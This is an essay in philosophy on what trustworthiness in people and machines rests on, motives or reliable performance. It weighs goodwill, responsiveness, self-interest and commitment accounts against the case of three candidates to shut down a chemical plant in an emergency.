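# Motives or track record: what should trust in a person or a machine rest on?

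## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on, including friends and relatives, but also pilots, surgeons and strangers who give directions. It is a fairly young topic in philosophy. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the essay from which much of the later debate starts, Annette Baier (1986) remarked on a "strange silence" about trust in the tradition of moral philosophy. Philosophers have since written a great deal about trust, but they disagree about what makes an agent worthy of it. Some require certain inner qualities, such as concern for the people who depend on the agent. Others require only that the agent competently and reliably does what it is committed or obliged to do. The disagreement matters for machines as well as people, because machines are now given tasks in which a failure can kill someone.

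Reliance is simpler than trust. To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, described it in terms of planning, saying that a person who relies on an event works around the supposition that it will happen. People rely on chairs and the weather in this sense. They can rely on something without being certain of it, as when a walker with no other way across a river uses an old bridge she doubts will hold. Expecting something is not enough for reliance. Karen Jones says in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the manuscript of an article published in 2012, that we count on something when we build an expectation into our plans and will end up worse off if it proves false. A man may expect his neighbour's porch light to come on at six, but he relies on it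 only once he has left his torch at home.

Most philosophers take trust to be a kind of reliance with something added. They usually describe it as a three-term relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. In Baier's version, A trusts B with C, where C is something valued, such as a child, a secret or A's own health. People also say simply that A trusts B, and some philosophers think this two-term trust is more basic, because an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. The three-term form is more useful for choosing someone to do a job, since a person can deserve trust in one matter and not in another.

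In Baier's version, trust is risky because B needs some freedom to decide how to look after C, and that freedom also allows harm that A may not notice. If A removes all of that freedom, A has stopped trusting B. For example, if A trusts B to drive the car straight home but then secretly follows B the whole way, the trust seems to have gone. Not every precaution ends trust, since parents who lend their teenager a car can buy extra insurance and still trust the driver.

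Trust is reliance plus something more, and Baier looked for the extra element in what happens when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They had only counted on his regularity, as they might have counted on the church bells. But suppose a neighbour with a coach to catch had asked Kant to knock on her door at five, and he had agreed and then not bothered. She would have been no later than in Baier's version, but she would have had a complaint against him that the other neighbours lacked.

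Most writers who separate trust from reliance now say the difference is that trust can be betrayed. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, require any definition to explain why people respond to a breach of trust with blame and to failed reliance with disappointment. "Betrayal" is a slightly technical word here, because, as Hieronymi (2008) points out in *The Reasons of Trust*, it would be an exaggeration to call a small lapse a betrayal, yet the two reactions differ in kind even in small matters. There is at least one apparent exception, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Some parents leave the house to a teenager whom they half expect to abuse the trust, hoping that the gesture will teach responsibility. If it fails, the parents may well be disappointed without having been betrayed.

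Trustworthiness is a property of an agent, while trust is an attitude someone takes towards that agent. Jones connects the two by analogy with the emotions. Trust is the fitting response to what is trustworthy, just as fear is to what is dangerous and shame is to what is shameful. So a theory of trust has to match a theory of trustworthiness. Someone who thinks trustworthiness requires integrity cannot also hold that trust is just the expectation of a good result, because that expectation would respond to reliability rather than integrity.

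### Competence, willingness and the reason for it

Nearly every theory requires a trustworthy agent to be both competent and willing to do what others trust it to do. Competence includes the judgement that the task calls for, and even trivial errands call for some. One of Baier's readers objected that a parent who sends a child to post a letter at the corner leaves the child nothing to decide. Baier replied that in Washington the authorities seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. If that happens, the parent trusts the child to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. Competence also includes knowing where the task ends. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way "however great his good will".

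Willingness is the disposition to use that ability for the purpose at hand. A brilliant surgeon who often fails to turn up is competent but lacks willingness. For a machine, willingness can only mean that it is disposed to do the task when the occasion arises.

Philosophers disagree over whether there is a third condition, about why the agent is willing. Baier's shopkeeper takes precautions against poisoned food. He may do so because poisoned customers are bad for profits, because he does not want his customers to come to harm, or both. The food is equally safe if the precautions are the same. On a motive-based account, an agent is trustworthy only if a certain kind of motive makes it reliable. For Baier this motive was goodwill, while Jones later required that the agent treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act. On a motive-neutral account, no particular motive is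 needed. Philosophers who think motives matter also disagree over the details. *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer 2024) lists among the open disputes whether the concern for the truster must be direct, and whether it must come from realising that one is being trusted.

### Three candidates for an emergency shutdown

Suppose that a chemical plant stands next to a town. If a reaction runs out of control, someone or something has to shut the plant down within minutes, perhaps on the strength of instruments that contradict each other. A late shutdown could send toxic gas into the streets. A needless one costs production and makes people slower to believe the next alarm. The owners have three candidates for the job:

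- Operator A has twenty faultless years and works only for the bonus.
- Operator B cares about the town and has two years' record.
- Controller C, an automatic system, has the best test results and no known feelings.

If trustworthiness requires concern for the people at risk, then A has a defect that another twenty faultless years would not fix. If it requires only competent and reliable performance of one's duty, then neither A's bonus nor B's affection for the town in itself affects how trustworthy they are. Their motives might still be evidence of how each will behave on a bad night, but that claim needs separate support.

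### Trusting, being trustworthy and being the one to rely on

Three questions about the plant are easy to confuse. Do the owners trust the candidate or merely rely on it? Is the candidate trustworthy? Should the owners put it in charge?

Whether an attitude counts as trust is a question about the truster. Holton uses the example of the trust circle, a drama class exercise in which a person closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. Suppose she doubts that they will catch her but still lets herself fall, for the good of the group. Holton counts this as trust. Hieronymi calls it entrusting and thinks it falls short of full trust, which includes the belief that the others will do their part. She supports this with the example of two friends who have arranged to have dinner. One hears that the other has had a more attractive invitation and doubts that she will come, but goes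 to the restaurant anyway. When the invited friend arrives and hears the story, the doubt strikes her more than the decision to overcome it. The argument has force, because a friend's doubt can hurt. But settling who is right about the word "trust" would not help the woman in the circle judge whether the others are dependable or whether she ought to fall.

The example also points to a difficulty in the standard picture. People can decide to rely on someone because it would be useful, but it seems they cannot come to trust someone for that reason, just as they cannot come to believe something because the belief would be convenient. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats this as a puzzle about how trust could involve reliance at all.

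Trust can be foolish even when the person trusted deserves it. A traveller who hands his savings to a stranger picked at random may happen on an honest one. His trust fits the stranger, who really is honest, but he had no good reason to give it, and Jones says that fit does not make trust justified all things considered. Conversely, someone with good evidence may reasonably trust a person who turns out to be a fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust "well-grounded" when the other party is in fact trustworthy and "justified" when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence.

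Whether to rely on an agent also depends on things such as the stakes, the safeguards and the alternatives. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, perhaps counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. People may also choose not to rely on a colleague they trust completely, simply because she is busy. The owners of the plant could therefore put A in charge without trusting A, because the bonus makes A predictable. They could also trust B and still think two years too short a record for this job. Either choice would be coherent, though it might be wrong for other reasons.

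Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and one can change without the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. It distinguishes both trust and reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which means taking correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A user who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will score well on most tasks without ever having told good advice from bad, and a questionnaire about the user's trust would not reveal this.

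The word "trustworthiness" is used in several senses. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that some authors use it for an objective attribute of the trusted party and others for the truster's perception of that party. In the second sense, better advertising could make a system more "trustworthy". An international technical standard, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines the trustworthiness of an AI system as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". This makes verifiability part of trustworthiness, whereas in the philosophers' sense an agent could be trustworthy even if nobody could check. The European Union's AI Act, according to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, treats trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks. Regulators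 should ask whether risks are acceptable, but the answer bears mainly on whether to use a system, since a town might accept the risk of an operator whom nobody there would call trustworthy.

### Motive, moral understanding, remorse and inner experience

An agent's "inner make-up" can mean several things, and an agent can have some of them without the others. A motive is what moves an agent to act. For an artificial system, it is the goal or disposition that best explains the system's conduct, which does not assume that the system feels anything. Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that the agent can apply to new cases. It requires more than giving correct verdicts, which a person could learn by rote.

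A person can have a good motive but very little understanding. Baier describes a stranger in a library who seizes a reader from behind, frightening but not harming her, and explains with apparent sincerity that this was for her own good, to teach her caution. The stranger means well but fails to see that the reader's long-term safety was none of the stranger's business. An experienced blackmailer, by contrast, may be able to explain exactly why blackmail wrongs its victims, and recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar scheme, yet care only about the money.

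Remorse is the pained recognition of having wronged someone. Because it comes after the act, it does not guarantee any particular motive beforehand. A drunk driver may feel sincere remorse each morning and still drive drunk again that night. Remorse also does not require a full understanding of the wrong. A small child may cry over having hurt her brother with a trick but not know why it would be wrong to play the same trick on a classmate. A person may also understand a wrong fully and feel no pain at having done it.

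Inner experience is conscious feeling; an agent has it if there is something it is like to be that agent. Mice presumably have it, though people don't credit them with moral understanding. Of the items here, only remorse requires inner experience, because pain is part of its definition. A motive, in the sense that applies to artificial systems, doesn't require it. For example, the goal of winning explains a chess program's moves whether or not the program feels anything.

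The descriptions of the three candidates contain less information about these matters than they may appear to. Operator A works for the bonus, but may understand better than anyone at the plant why a gas release would wrong the townspeople, and might feel terrible remorse after one. Operator B's concern for the townspeople does not show that B would recognise a wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Controller C's "no known feelings" means only that nobody knows of any. It does not establish whether C feels anything or what goal best explains its excellent test results.

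## Goodwill and responsiveness to being relied on

The best-known motive-based account began with Baier, who thought that a person who trusts is relying on someone else's goodwill. She argued from betrayal, in roughly these steps:

1. Someone who trusts another person risks betrayal, or at least a let-down, and not only disappointment.
2. Someone who relies only on another person's fear, habits or self-interest risks disappointment but not betrayal.
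3. So trust must be reliance on a motive of some other kind.
4. Someone who relies on another person's goodwill does risk betrayal.
5. So trust is reliance on another person's goodwill.

She called this a first approximation, and summed it up as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

In Baier's example of a shop where someone might poison the food, a poisoner who slips past the security guards terribly wrongs the customers but does not betray their trust, because they had already stopped trusting him and were relying only on his fear. The shopkeeper is a mixed case, since customers can rely on his greed and also trust his goodwill, at least, Baier adds, as long as his wish to keep them unharmed does not interfere with his profits. If tamper-proof lids would cost him more than the sales he would lose without them, customers who rely on his greed have no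 reason to expect the lids. Customers who count on his goodwill may not have much more reason, since goodwill in Baier's sense can be quite weak.

Her second step is open to doubt. Suppose an employer checks the accounts every Friday and relies only on his bookkeeper's fear of the check. If he is ill one Friday and she takes the money, Baier would presumably say that she has wronged him without betraying him, and he may blame himself for having no other safeguard. But many people would still call it a betrayal, because she had accepted the job. For them, betrayal depends on what she owed him, whatever motive he was counting on. Katherine Hawley's account, which bases trust on commitments, starts from a similar thought.

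The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step, because people have motives other than fear, habit, self-interest and goodwill. A woman may keep a promise because she thinks promises are binding, without caring much about the man she made it to, and he could surely feel betrayed if she broke it.

### What each side relies on

Baier had a practical reason for caring about motives: trust gives people discretion. She describes an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife, who makes decisions all day that he never sees. If he concludes that only the fear of losing her home keeps her at her duties, he would be sensible to cut her discretion to almost nothing, because fear secures only conduct that someone can check, and she could use her discretion against him unnoticed. Baier doesn't think he must demand pure motives, though. He can reasonably go on trusting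 a wife whose motives conflict, in her view, as long as he is confident that the ones in his favour will win.

The same marriage led her to a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent. The relationship is bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of that reliance. A wife who learns that her husband counts on her fear will look for ways to be less exposed to him, and a husband who learns that his wife counts on his not noticing things will start to notice them. Love, a shared concern for the children and professional pride usually survive such a discovery and may even grow stronger.

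Baier acknowledged that the test has limits. Trust in the police to do their job properly involves some fear, and people who trust security officers with national secrets do not mind being ignorant of those secrets. The test also depends on people normally resenting others who exploit their fear or spinelessness. If they don't, she admitted, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass". She also worried that the test examines relationships one at a time, leaving out the wider network of trust around them, and that it barely applies to brief encounters between strangers.

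The test applies to relationships, though, and does not single out goodwill. A man who works only for his wages knows that his employer relies on his wanting them, and knowing this doesn't make him want them any less. Their arrangement can pass the test even if neither cares about the other.

### The confidence trickster and the participant stance

Richard Holton objected in 1994 that a confidence trickster can "rely on your goodwill without trusting you" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The trickster needs his victim to be kind, because an unkind person would not hand over the money. If she refuses, he may be annoyed, but he has no grounds to feel betrayed. So trusting someone takes more than relying on their goodwill.

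In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley develops the objection with the fraudster Bernie Madoff. He imagines Madoff telling a potential investor that he has almost all the capital for a deal and needs her money to save it. Madoff expects her to help because he is counting on her, yet if she declines, he will shrug and find someone else. Cogley answers that people who trust someone believe they are *entitled* to that person's goodwill, as friends are, and a swindler can hardly believe he is entitled to his victim's.

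This objection is about the person who relies on someone else. It doesn't show that a trustworthy person can lack goodwill, since the victim's kindness may be exactly what makes her worthy of an honest person's trust. The objection that people can apparently deserve trust without any goodwill matters more for choosing an operator. A separated husband may trust his wife with their son even though the couple detest each other. Baier could reply that the wife still cares about the boy, whom the husband also cares about. But a patient may also trust a surgeon who dislikes him and has no special concern for his health to operate as carefully on him as on anyone else. Counting her professional conscience as goodwill would make the term very broad.

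Holton's own proposal defines trust by the attitude of the person who trusts, not by the motive of the person trusted. He suggests that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", an idea he took from P. F. Strawson. Taking this stance means treating someone as a person responsible for their actions rather than as an object. In the case of trust, it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. This fits the fact that you might feel betrayed by a friend who fails to wake you, but not by an alarm clock that fails to go off.

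Hawley objected with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her throughout as a responsible person. He still need not trust her to do it or feel betrayed when there is no dinner, because he may know that she would hate to make it a matter of trust between them. Holton could answer that the partner isn't ready to feel betrayed and so doesn't count as trusting her. That seems right, but then the account depends entirely on the readiness to feel betrayed, and we still need to know when that readiness is appropriate. Other critics point out that people sometimes fail by pure accident, and then a feeling of betrayal would be inappropriate however ready the truster was to have it.

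The proposal is also of limited use to the owners of a chemical plant, because the participant stance is something the truster takes up. The owners could take it towards both of their human candidates without learning anything about which of them deserves it.

### From goodwill to being counted on

Karen Jones at first kept goodwill in her account of trust but added to it. Her 1996 definition, which Cogley quotes, combines optimism that the other person's goodwill and competence will extend to the dealings in question with the expectation that this person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". That thought need not outweigh everything else, but if other considerations reliably overrode it, there would be no trust.

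The second part helps explain why trust is sometimes unwelcome. Suppose an acquaintance starts calling you at midnight with his troubles. You mind that he is counting on you, though you probably don't mind that he thinks you are kind.

Jones also thought of the optimism as a feeling, closer to hope than to prediction, because trust affects how people interpret what they see. Othello trusts Iago and so misses signs of danger that would be obvious to anyone else. Cogley replies that a belief can bias people in the same way. Like Hieronymi, he thinks that hope without belief is not enough for trust, since a woman who stops checking up on an unfaithful husband, merely hoping that he will keep his word, is gambling.

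By 2012 Jones had dropped goodwill from her account of trust. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she explains that neither she nor Baier had defined it. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it excludes too many people, including the surgeon who dislikes her patient. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes "a meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, whether or not it concerns the truster. Requiring only the absence of ill will does not help either, since Jones remarks that on a bad morning she may snarl at the whole world and still come through for some of the people counting on her.

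She then asked what the acceptable motives have in common. A good friend takes the fact that you are counting on her as a reason to act, and so does a conscientious doctor. Their motives differ, but both lead them to give weight to the same consideration. Jones concluded that this responsiveness was what mattered and that the motives behind it could vary. Her later definition, which she calls basic trustworthiness, is as follows. B is trustworthy towards A in a domain D if and only if:

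- B is competent in D; and
- if A were to count on B in D, B would take that fact to be a compelling reason for action.

A stronger reason can outweigh a compelling one, but not easily. B need not think about it every time, because people form habits of doing what others depend on and may have to reflect only when tempted to break them. But B must be able to recognise when A is counting on them and roughly for what. Otherwise B may become a meddler who constantly imagines that others depend on them, or may let things drop because they never notice. Jones thinks that Kant was probably trustworthy about the time, because he was an obliging man who would have wanted to help if he had known that his neighbours were setting their day by his walks. But his walks did not express this trustworthiness as long as he didn't know.

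Fear fails the new test as it failed Baier's. A frightened man may keep careful track of what his boss expects, but only because it helps him predict what she will punish. If he knows he won't be punished on some occasion, her counting on him no longer moves him then, even if he is still afraid of her in general.

Jones makes the same argument about self-interest against Russell Hardin, who held that people are trustworthy when looking after our interests serves their own, usually because they want the relationship to continue. In Hardin's example, from *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer lends regimental funds to the merchant Trifonov, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. While the arrangement was profitable, he had behaved just as he would have if he cared that the officer was counting on him.

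### What the concept is for

Besides giving examples, Jones defends the definition by asking what we need the concept of trust for. She thinks philosophers have compared their intuitions about trust for long enough without agreeing. Her answer in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* starts from the fact that we cannot do everything ourselves, so we have to depend on other people, who can harm us as well as help us. We control a river with embankments. A dog can adjust to what another dog is about to do, but people can also take into account, when they decide what to do, that someone else's plans depend on them. (Whether an artificial system can do this is disputed.) We have a strong interest in encouraging people to respond to this dependence, and we need a word to do that. Parents use the idea when they tell a child that her brother was counting on her.

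Jones contrasts this with a concept that counts people as trustworthy if they are likely enough to do the job, whether out of fear, vanity, virtue or anything else. She argues that such a concept would be useless because the people it covered would have nothing else in common. We couldn't explain their conduct by calling them trustworthy, or say how to produce more people like them.

This seems too strong. Engineers call bridges reliable whether they stand up because of good steel or frequent inspection, and the word is useful to anyone who has to cross. An employer can also promote dependable work, for example by paying well and checking often, without knowing why each person works dependably. Jones gives a good reason for having a concept of responsiveness to dependence, but it doesn't follow that we should use this concept when choosing someone for a dangerous job. There is also disagreement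 about whether responsiveness distinguishes trust at all. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that responsiveness theories don't separate trust from either mere reliance or distrust, and that a theory based on commitments does better.

A further difficulty is that people often don't know that someone trusts them, a possibility Baier allowed for. A passenger asleep on a night train trusts the stranger opposite, who may never think about it. Jones's definition is about what someone *would* do if they noticed, so the stranger can still have the right disposition. But if trust always meant relying on the other person to respond to being trusted, the passenger would be relying on a response that isn't happening.

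Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2017, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) deal mainly with openly shown trust. On their view, the truster makes it clear that she is relying on the other person and expects them to treat this "manifest fact" as a reason to do what she is relying on them to do. Showing trust can therefore strengthen the responsiveness it depends on. If a manager tells a new employee, "I'm leaving you the keys, and I won't be checking," the employee gains another reason to lock up properly.

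Why this should work is less certain. Pettit had argued in an earlier article that people want esteem and will behave in ways that earn it. Jones objects that wanting esteem ties a person only loosely to what others need from him, because he can look dependable without being dependable. McGeer had separately criticised esteem as an unstable and manipulative basis for trust. Jones prefers McGeer's idea of hopeful trust, in which the truster shows the other person a picture of himself as capable and responsive, and he grows into it. Most people have seen something like this happen with children, but it is a psychological claim, and Jones supports it with everyday observation rather than experiments. A show of trust also can't do much for competence, since the employee may now be determined to lock up and still not know about the back door.

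### Trustworthiness as a virtue

Some philosophers think trustworthiness requires more than responding to particular people in particular matters. In *How Can I Be Trusted*, Potter treats trust as a matter of taking responsibility as much as taking risks, and trustworthiness as a virtue. She defines a trustworthy person as someone who can be counted on, because of the sort of person they are, to take care of what others entrust to them. Following Aristotle, she adds that this care must be neither excessive nor deficient. She calls this full trustworthiness, as distinct from specific trustworthiness, which someone may show in one relationship and lack in another. The idea is attractive because it explains why some people are dependable with everyone, even strangers who could do nothing for them in return.

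Jones objects that a virtue cannot require people to act against it. Honesty, for example, can never require a lie, though justice may. But trustworthiness, she argues, can require someone to be untrustworthy. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she imagines a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal army. The generals are counting on the spy to help them, and the liberation army is counting on the spy to stop them. The spy can be trustworthy towards one side only by being untrustworthy towards the other. The two sides want contradictory things, so the conflict is unlike having too little money to help two friends, which more money would solve.

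The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies for Potter. She could say that the spy disappoints the generals' trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. Both replies seem available to her, because on her view a fully trustworthy person responds to trust appropriately, given justice and the other virtues, and justice gives the generals no claim to the spy's help. But on either reply, it would be true to tell the generals that their new officer is a fully trustworthy person, and they would be ruined if they relied on it. Anyone who depends on an agent needs to know who can count on that agent, and for what.

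### Operators A and B

The same problem can arise at the chemical plant. The owners rely on the operator to keep production going, and the townspeople rely on the operator to shut the plant down in time. On most nights the operator doesn't have to choose between them, but when the instruments contradict each other, the operator may have to let one group down.

Operator A, who works only for the bonus, does not merit trust on Baier's, Jones's or Potter's account. On Baier's, the owners can rely on A but have no goodwill to trust. On Jones's, A treats the town's dependence only as a sign of what will earn money. Jones would want to know what A would do on a night when a shutdown cost A the bonus. If A would still shut the plant down promptly because people live downwind, the owners were wrong to say that A works only for the bonus. None of this shows that A is likely to make the wrong decision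 while the bonus rewards the right one, but it does give the owners a reason to look closely at what the bonus rewards.

Baier's disclosure test gives a different result. A knows that the owners rely on the bonus and still wants it just as much. The arrangement with Operator B could be less stable. Suppose the owners pay B less than A because they are sure that B would never abandon the town. Baier noticed that people may withdraw their generosity when they discover that others are counting on it and giving nothing back, and B might well do so on learning this.

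B's concern for the town is the kind of motive that Baier asks for, and it would normally lead B to treat the town's dependence as a compelling reason, as Jones requires. But it doesn't show that B is competent, which all of these accounts also require. It also makes B more clearly trustworthy towards the townspeople than towards the owners, who should realise this before the two groups want different things. B might also care too much. An operator who shuts the plant down at every odd reading out of love for the town is excessive in Potter's sense, and after a few such shutdowns the residents may stop leaving their houses when the alarm sounds.

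## Accounts that require no good motive

Operator A works only for the bonus, but may still be the candidate most likely to shut the plant down in time. Some social scientists think trust is only about this likelihood. The sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed in 1988 that trusting someone means thinking they are likely enough to do a certain thing, when one has to act before one can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Jones, calls such theories "risk-assessment views". On these views, people are trustworthy if they are willing to do what others count on them to do, whatever their motive.

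Another sociologist, James Coleman, was interested in why Americans had lost trust in their institutions, and wanted to work out first what placing trust in someone involves. He came to treat it as a kind of bet. Let p be the chance that the other person comes through, G the truster's gain if that happens, and L the truster's loss if it doesn't. In Coleman's model of 1990, a rational person relies on someone when

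pG > (1 − p)L

that is, when the gain multiplied by its chance is greater than the loss multiplied by its chance. This is the same as requiring p to be greater than L/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are the same size, any chance better than one half is enough. Suppose, though, that the owners of the plant gain 1 unit from a year without an accident, and that a gas release would cost 999. Then p has to be above 999/1000, or 0.999. With an operator whose p is 0.998, the owners can expect to gain 0.998 units and lose 1.998. They should turn this operator down, even though the operator would get through 998 years out of 1,000 without an accident.

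The answer depends on whose losses go into L. The owners get the gain, but most of the harm would fall on the town. If the owners count only the fines and repairs they would pay for, say 99 units, they will accept any operator above 0.99, which means accepting ten times the risk. The people who want our trust may also influence the figures. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing use stories to change how a recruit sees the gains and losses, so that involving friends and family looks like a gain instead of a loss. The recruit can then follow Coleman's rule and still make a bad decision.

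The rule applies to a bridge as well as to a person, and philosophers have criticised risk-assessment views for ignoring the difference between trust and reliance. The owners may not mind this, since it lets them use the same calculation for all three candidates. But they still need a value for p, and knowing why a candidate is likely to prove reliable would help them.

### Self-interest and good opinion

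Hardin's theory of "encapsulated interest" says that people can have a selfish reason to be trustworthy. If you leave a vase with someone who wants to stay on good terms with you, she has her own interest in keeping it safe, because breaking it would damage the relationship. The theory suits people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain. It also predicts trouble when a relationship is about to end, as it was between Trifonov and the officer.

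The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He seems to be trustworthy on Hardin's account, because he wants the relationship to continue and takes on enough of their interests to make sure that it does. The women would surely disagree that he is trustworthy if they knew why he wanted to keep them around.

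The best reply is that whether he is trustworthy depends on what the women trust him to do. They can trust him to pay their wages. But he hasn't taken on their interest in not being objectified, so by Hardin's own theory he is untrustworthy in that matter. Hardin could add that even the wages are less safe than they look, because the employer may lose interest in a woman as she gets older. This deals with much of the objection. But the women would probably say that he is an untrustworthy *employer*, not just untrustworthy in one matter, and it is hard to see how Hardin could account for that.

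Hardin's kind of self-interest also requires a relationship that is expected to continue. The wish for esteem, which Pettit discussed in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), can support trust even between strangers. A traveller might ask the woman in the next seat to watch his suitcase while he buys a coffee. By asking, he shows her and everyone nearby that he thinks she is decent, and she can keep that good opinion only by watching the suitcase. His trust therefore gives her a reason to do as he asked, even if she doesn't care about him or his luggage.

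Jones's worry about people who only look dependable applies to a chemical plant's control room at night, where nobody will know how carefully the operator read the instruments unless something goes wrong. The wish for esteem could even do harm, because an operator who badly wants colleagues' respect may delay a shutdown for a few minutes for fear of looking foolish if the alarm turns out to be false.

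### Commitments

Other philosophers start from what a person ought to do rather than what the person wants. Margaret Urban Walker, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, thinks that when we trust people we expect them to act as they should, and don't merely predict that they will. They may do so out of goodwill, pride in their role or fear of penalties. Katherine Hawley thought that this left a question open, namely when we are entitled to expect such things of someone. Her answer was that we are entitled to when the person has a commitment. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, quotes her definitions from 2014, which come to this:

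- To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment.
- To distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and yet not to rely on them to meet it.

Hawley used "commitment" very broadly. People acquire commitments by making promises, taking a job or simply being in a certain position, and a commitment can be unspoken, trivial or unwelcome. The commitment need not be to the person who trusts. If your daughter's friend promises to drive her home from a party, and you have several glasses of wine because you no longer need to fetch her, you are trusting the friend to keep a promise made to your daughter. Hawley's partner relied on her to make dinner every night, but this wasn't trust, because she had no commitment to cook it.

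A person can have a moral obligation to do something without having made a commitment to do it. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in the desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows that there are no accepted limits on violence. Each has an obligation to let the other live, but neither has committed, even implicitly, to not harming the other. She concludes that it would be inappropriate for them either to trust or to distrust each other not to shoot. Shooting would show many vices, but not untrustworthiness.

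Hawley writes that to be trustworthy in some matter, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". To trust someone, you don't have to believe that they will act *because* of their commitment. So the bookkeeper can betray her employer even though he was relying only on her fear.

Hawley's main argument came from distrust, which she thought other philosophers had neglected. If trust were reliance on goodwill, distrust should involve expecting ill will. But we distrust careless people who wish us nothing but good. Ill will can also be present without distrust. Hawley asks us to imagine an honourable enemy who is campaigning to have her imprisoned for crimes she didn't commit. She can't rely on this person for help and knows that her enemy is doing everything possible to frustrate her, but she has no reason for distrust because the campaign is entirely honest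 and open. The example also counts against Hardin, since the enemy has taken on none of her interests.

Hawley defined trustworthiness in her 2019 book as living up to one's commitments, according to Metapsychology's review, *How To Be Trustworthy*. People can avoid breaking commitments by doing what they have undertaken, which takes competence as well as intention, or by declining to undertake it. So Hawley also asked for good judgement about what to take on. An operator who can't handle a certain kind of reading and warns the owners in advance is trustworthy in this sense, and might save lives.

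It seems to follow that someone who never commits to anything is perfectly trustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, noticed that many likeable but difficult people either commit themselves to too much or are too cautious about committing at all, and she called the cautious sort "incredibly annoying". But being annoying doesn't make someone untrustworthy. The owners need somebody who will take the job on and do it, so a record of unbroken promises is of little use to them if the candidate hardly ever made any.

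### Trouble with commitments

Andrew Kirton (2020, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia) objects that people sometimes trust others to act *against* their commitments. His example is an enlisted man whose ship sank. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The navy rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the enlisted man trusted them to ignore that commitment. He nearly drowned because they followed it, and he felt betrayed.

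Hawley could reply that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to help whoever was about to drown, and that the man trusted them to meet that one. Her idea of commitment is broad enough to include it. But if the only evidence for the commitment is that the man felt betrayed, the commitment can't also explain why his feeling was appropriate. Similarly, suppose the plant operator has promised the owners never to shut down without a supervisor's permission. If the plant needs to be shut down one night and the supervisor doesn't answer the phone, the people downwind are counting on the operator to break that promise.

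Jason D'Cruz gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. A financier buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default on their loans. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay but doesn't rely on them to do it, which Hawley's definition counts as distrust. That seems wrong, since he has only placed a bet. An earlier article by Tallant, *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, gives another counterexample. Ethel needs someone to water her plants while she is away. Alice promises to do it, but Ethel gives the job to Alistair, who has been having personal problems and would benefit from a reason to leave the house. Ethel isn't relying on Alice to keep her promise, but she doesn't distrust her.

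Tallant responds by defining distrust as not relying on someone *because of reservations* about their reliability. This handles Alice's case, but it's less clear that it handles the financier's, since he may well have bought the insurance because he doubted that the borrowers would pay. D'Cruz himself describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from relying on people, or from being vulnerable to them, when one sees them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. Rather than withdrawing, the financier has made himself dependent on the borrowers in a new way, by arranging to profit if they don't pay.

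Trust raises a matching difficulty. Tallant describes Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important work dinner and then hears from a friend that the company has a dire delivery record. She still believes that the company has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it because it is too late to arrange anything else, but she no longer trusts it. Tallant proposes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they *ought* to do it, and that they would if called upon. The enlisted man's trust fits this definition, as he presumably thought that the rescuers ought to go first to the drowning men. Tallant isn't persuaded by the case of the strangers in the desert. Hawley may be right that it would be inappropriate for them to trust each other, but one of them might do so anyway, believing that travellers shouldn't shoot one another.

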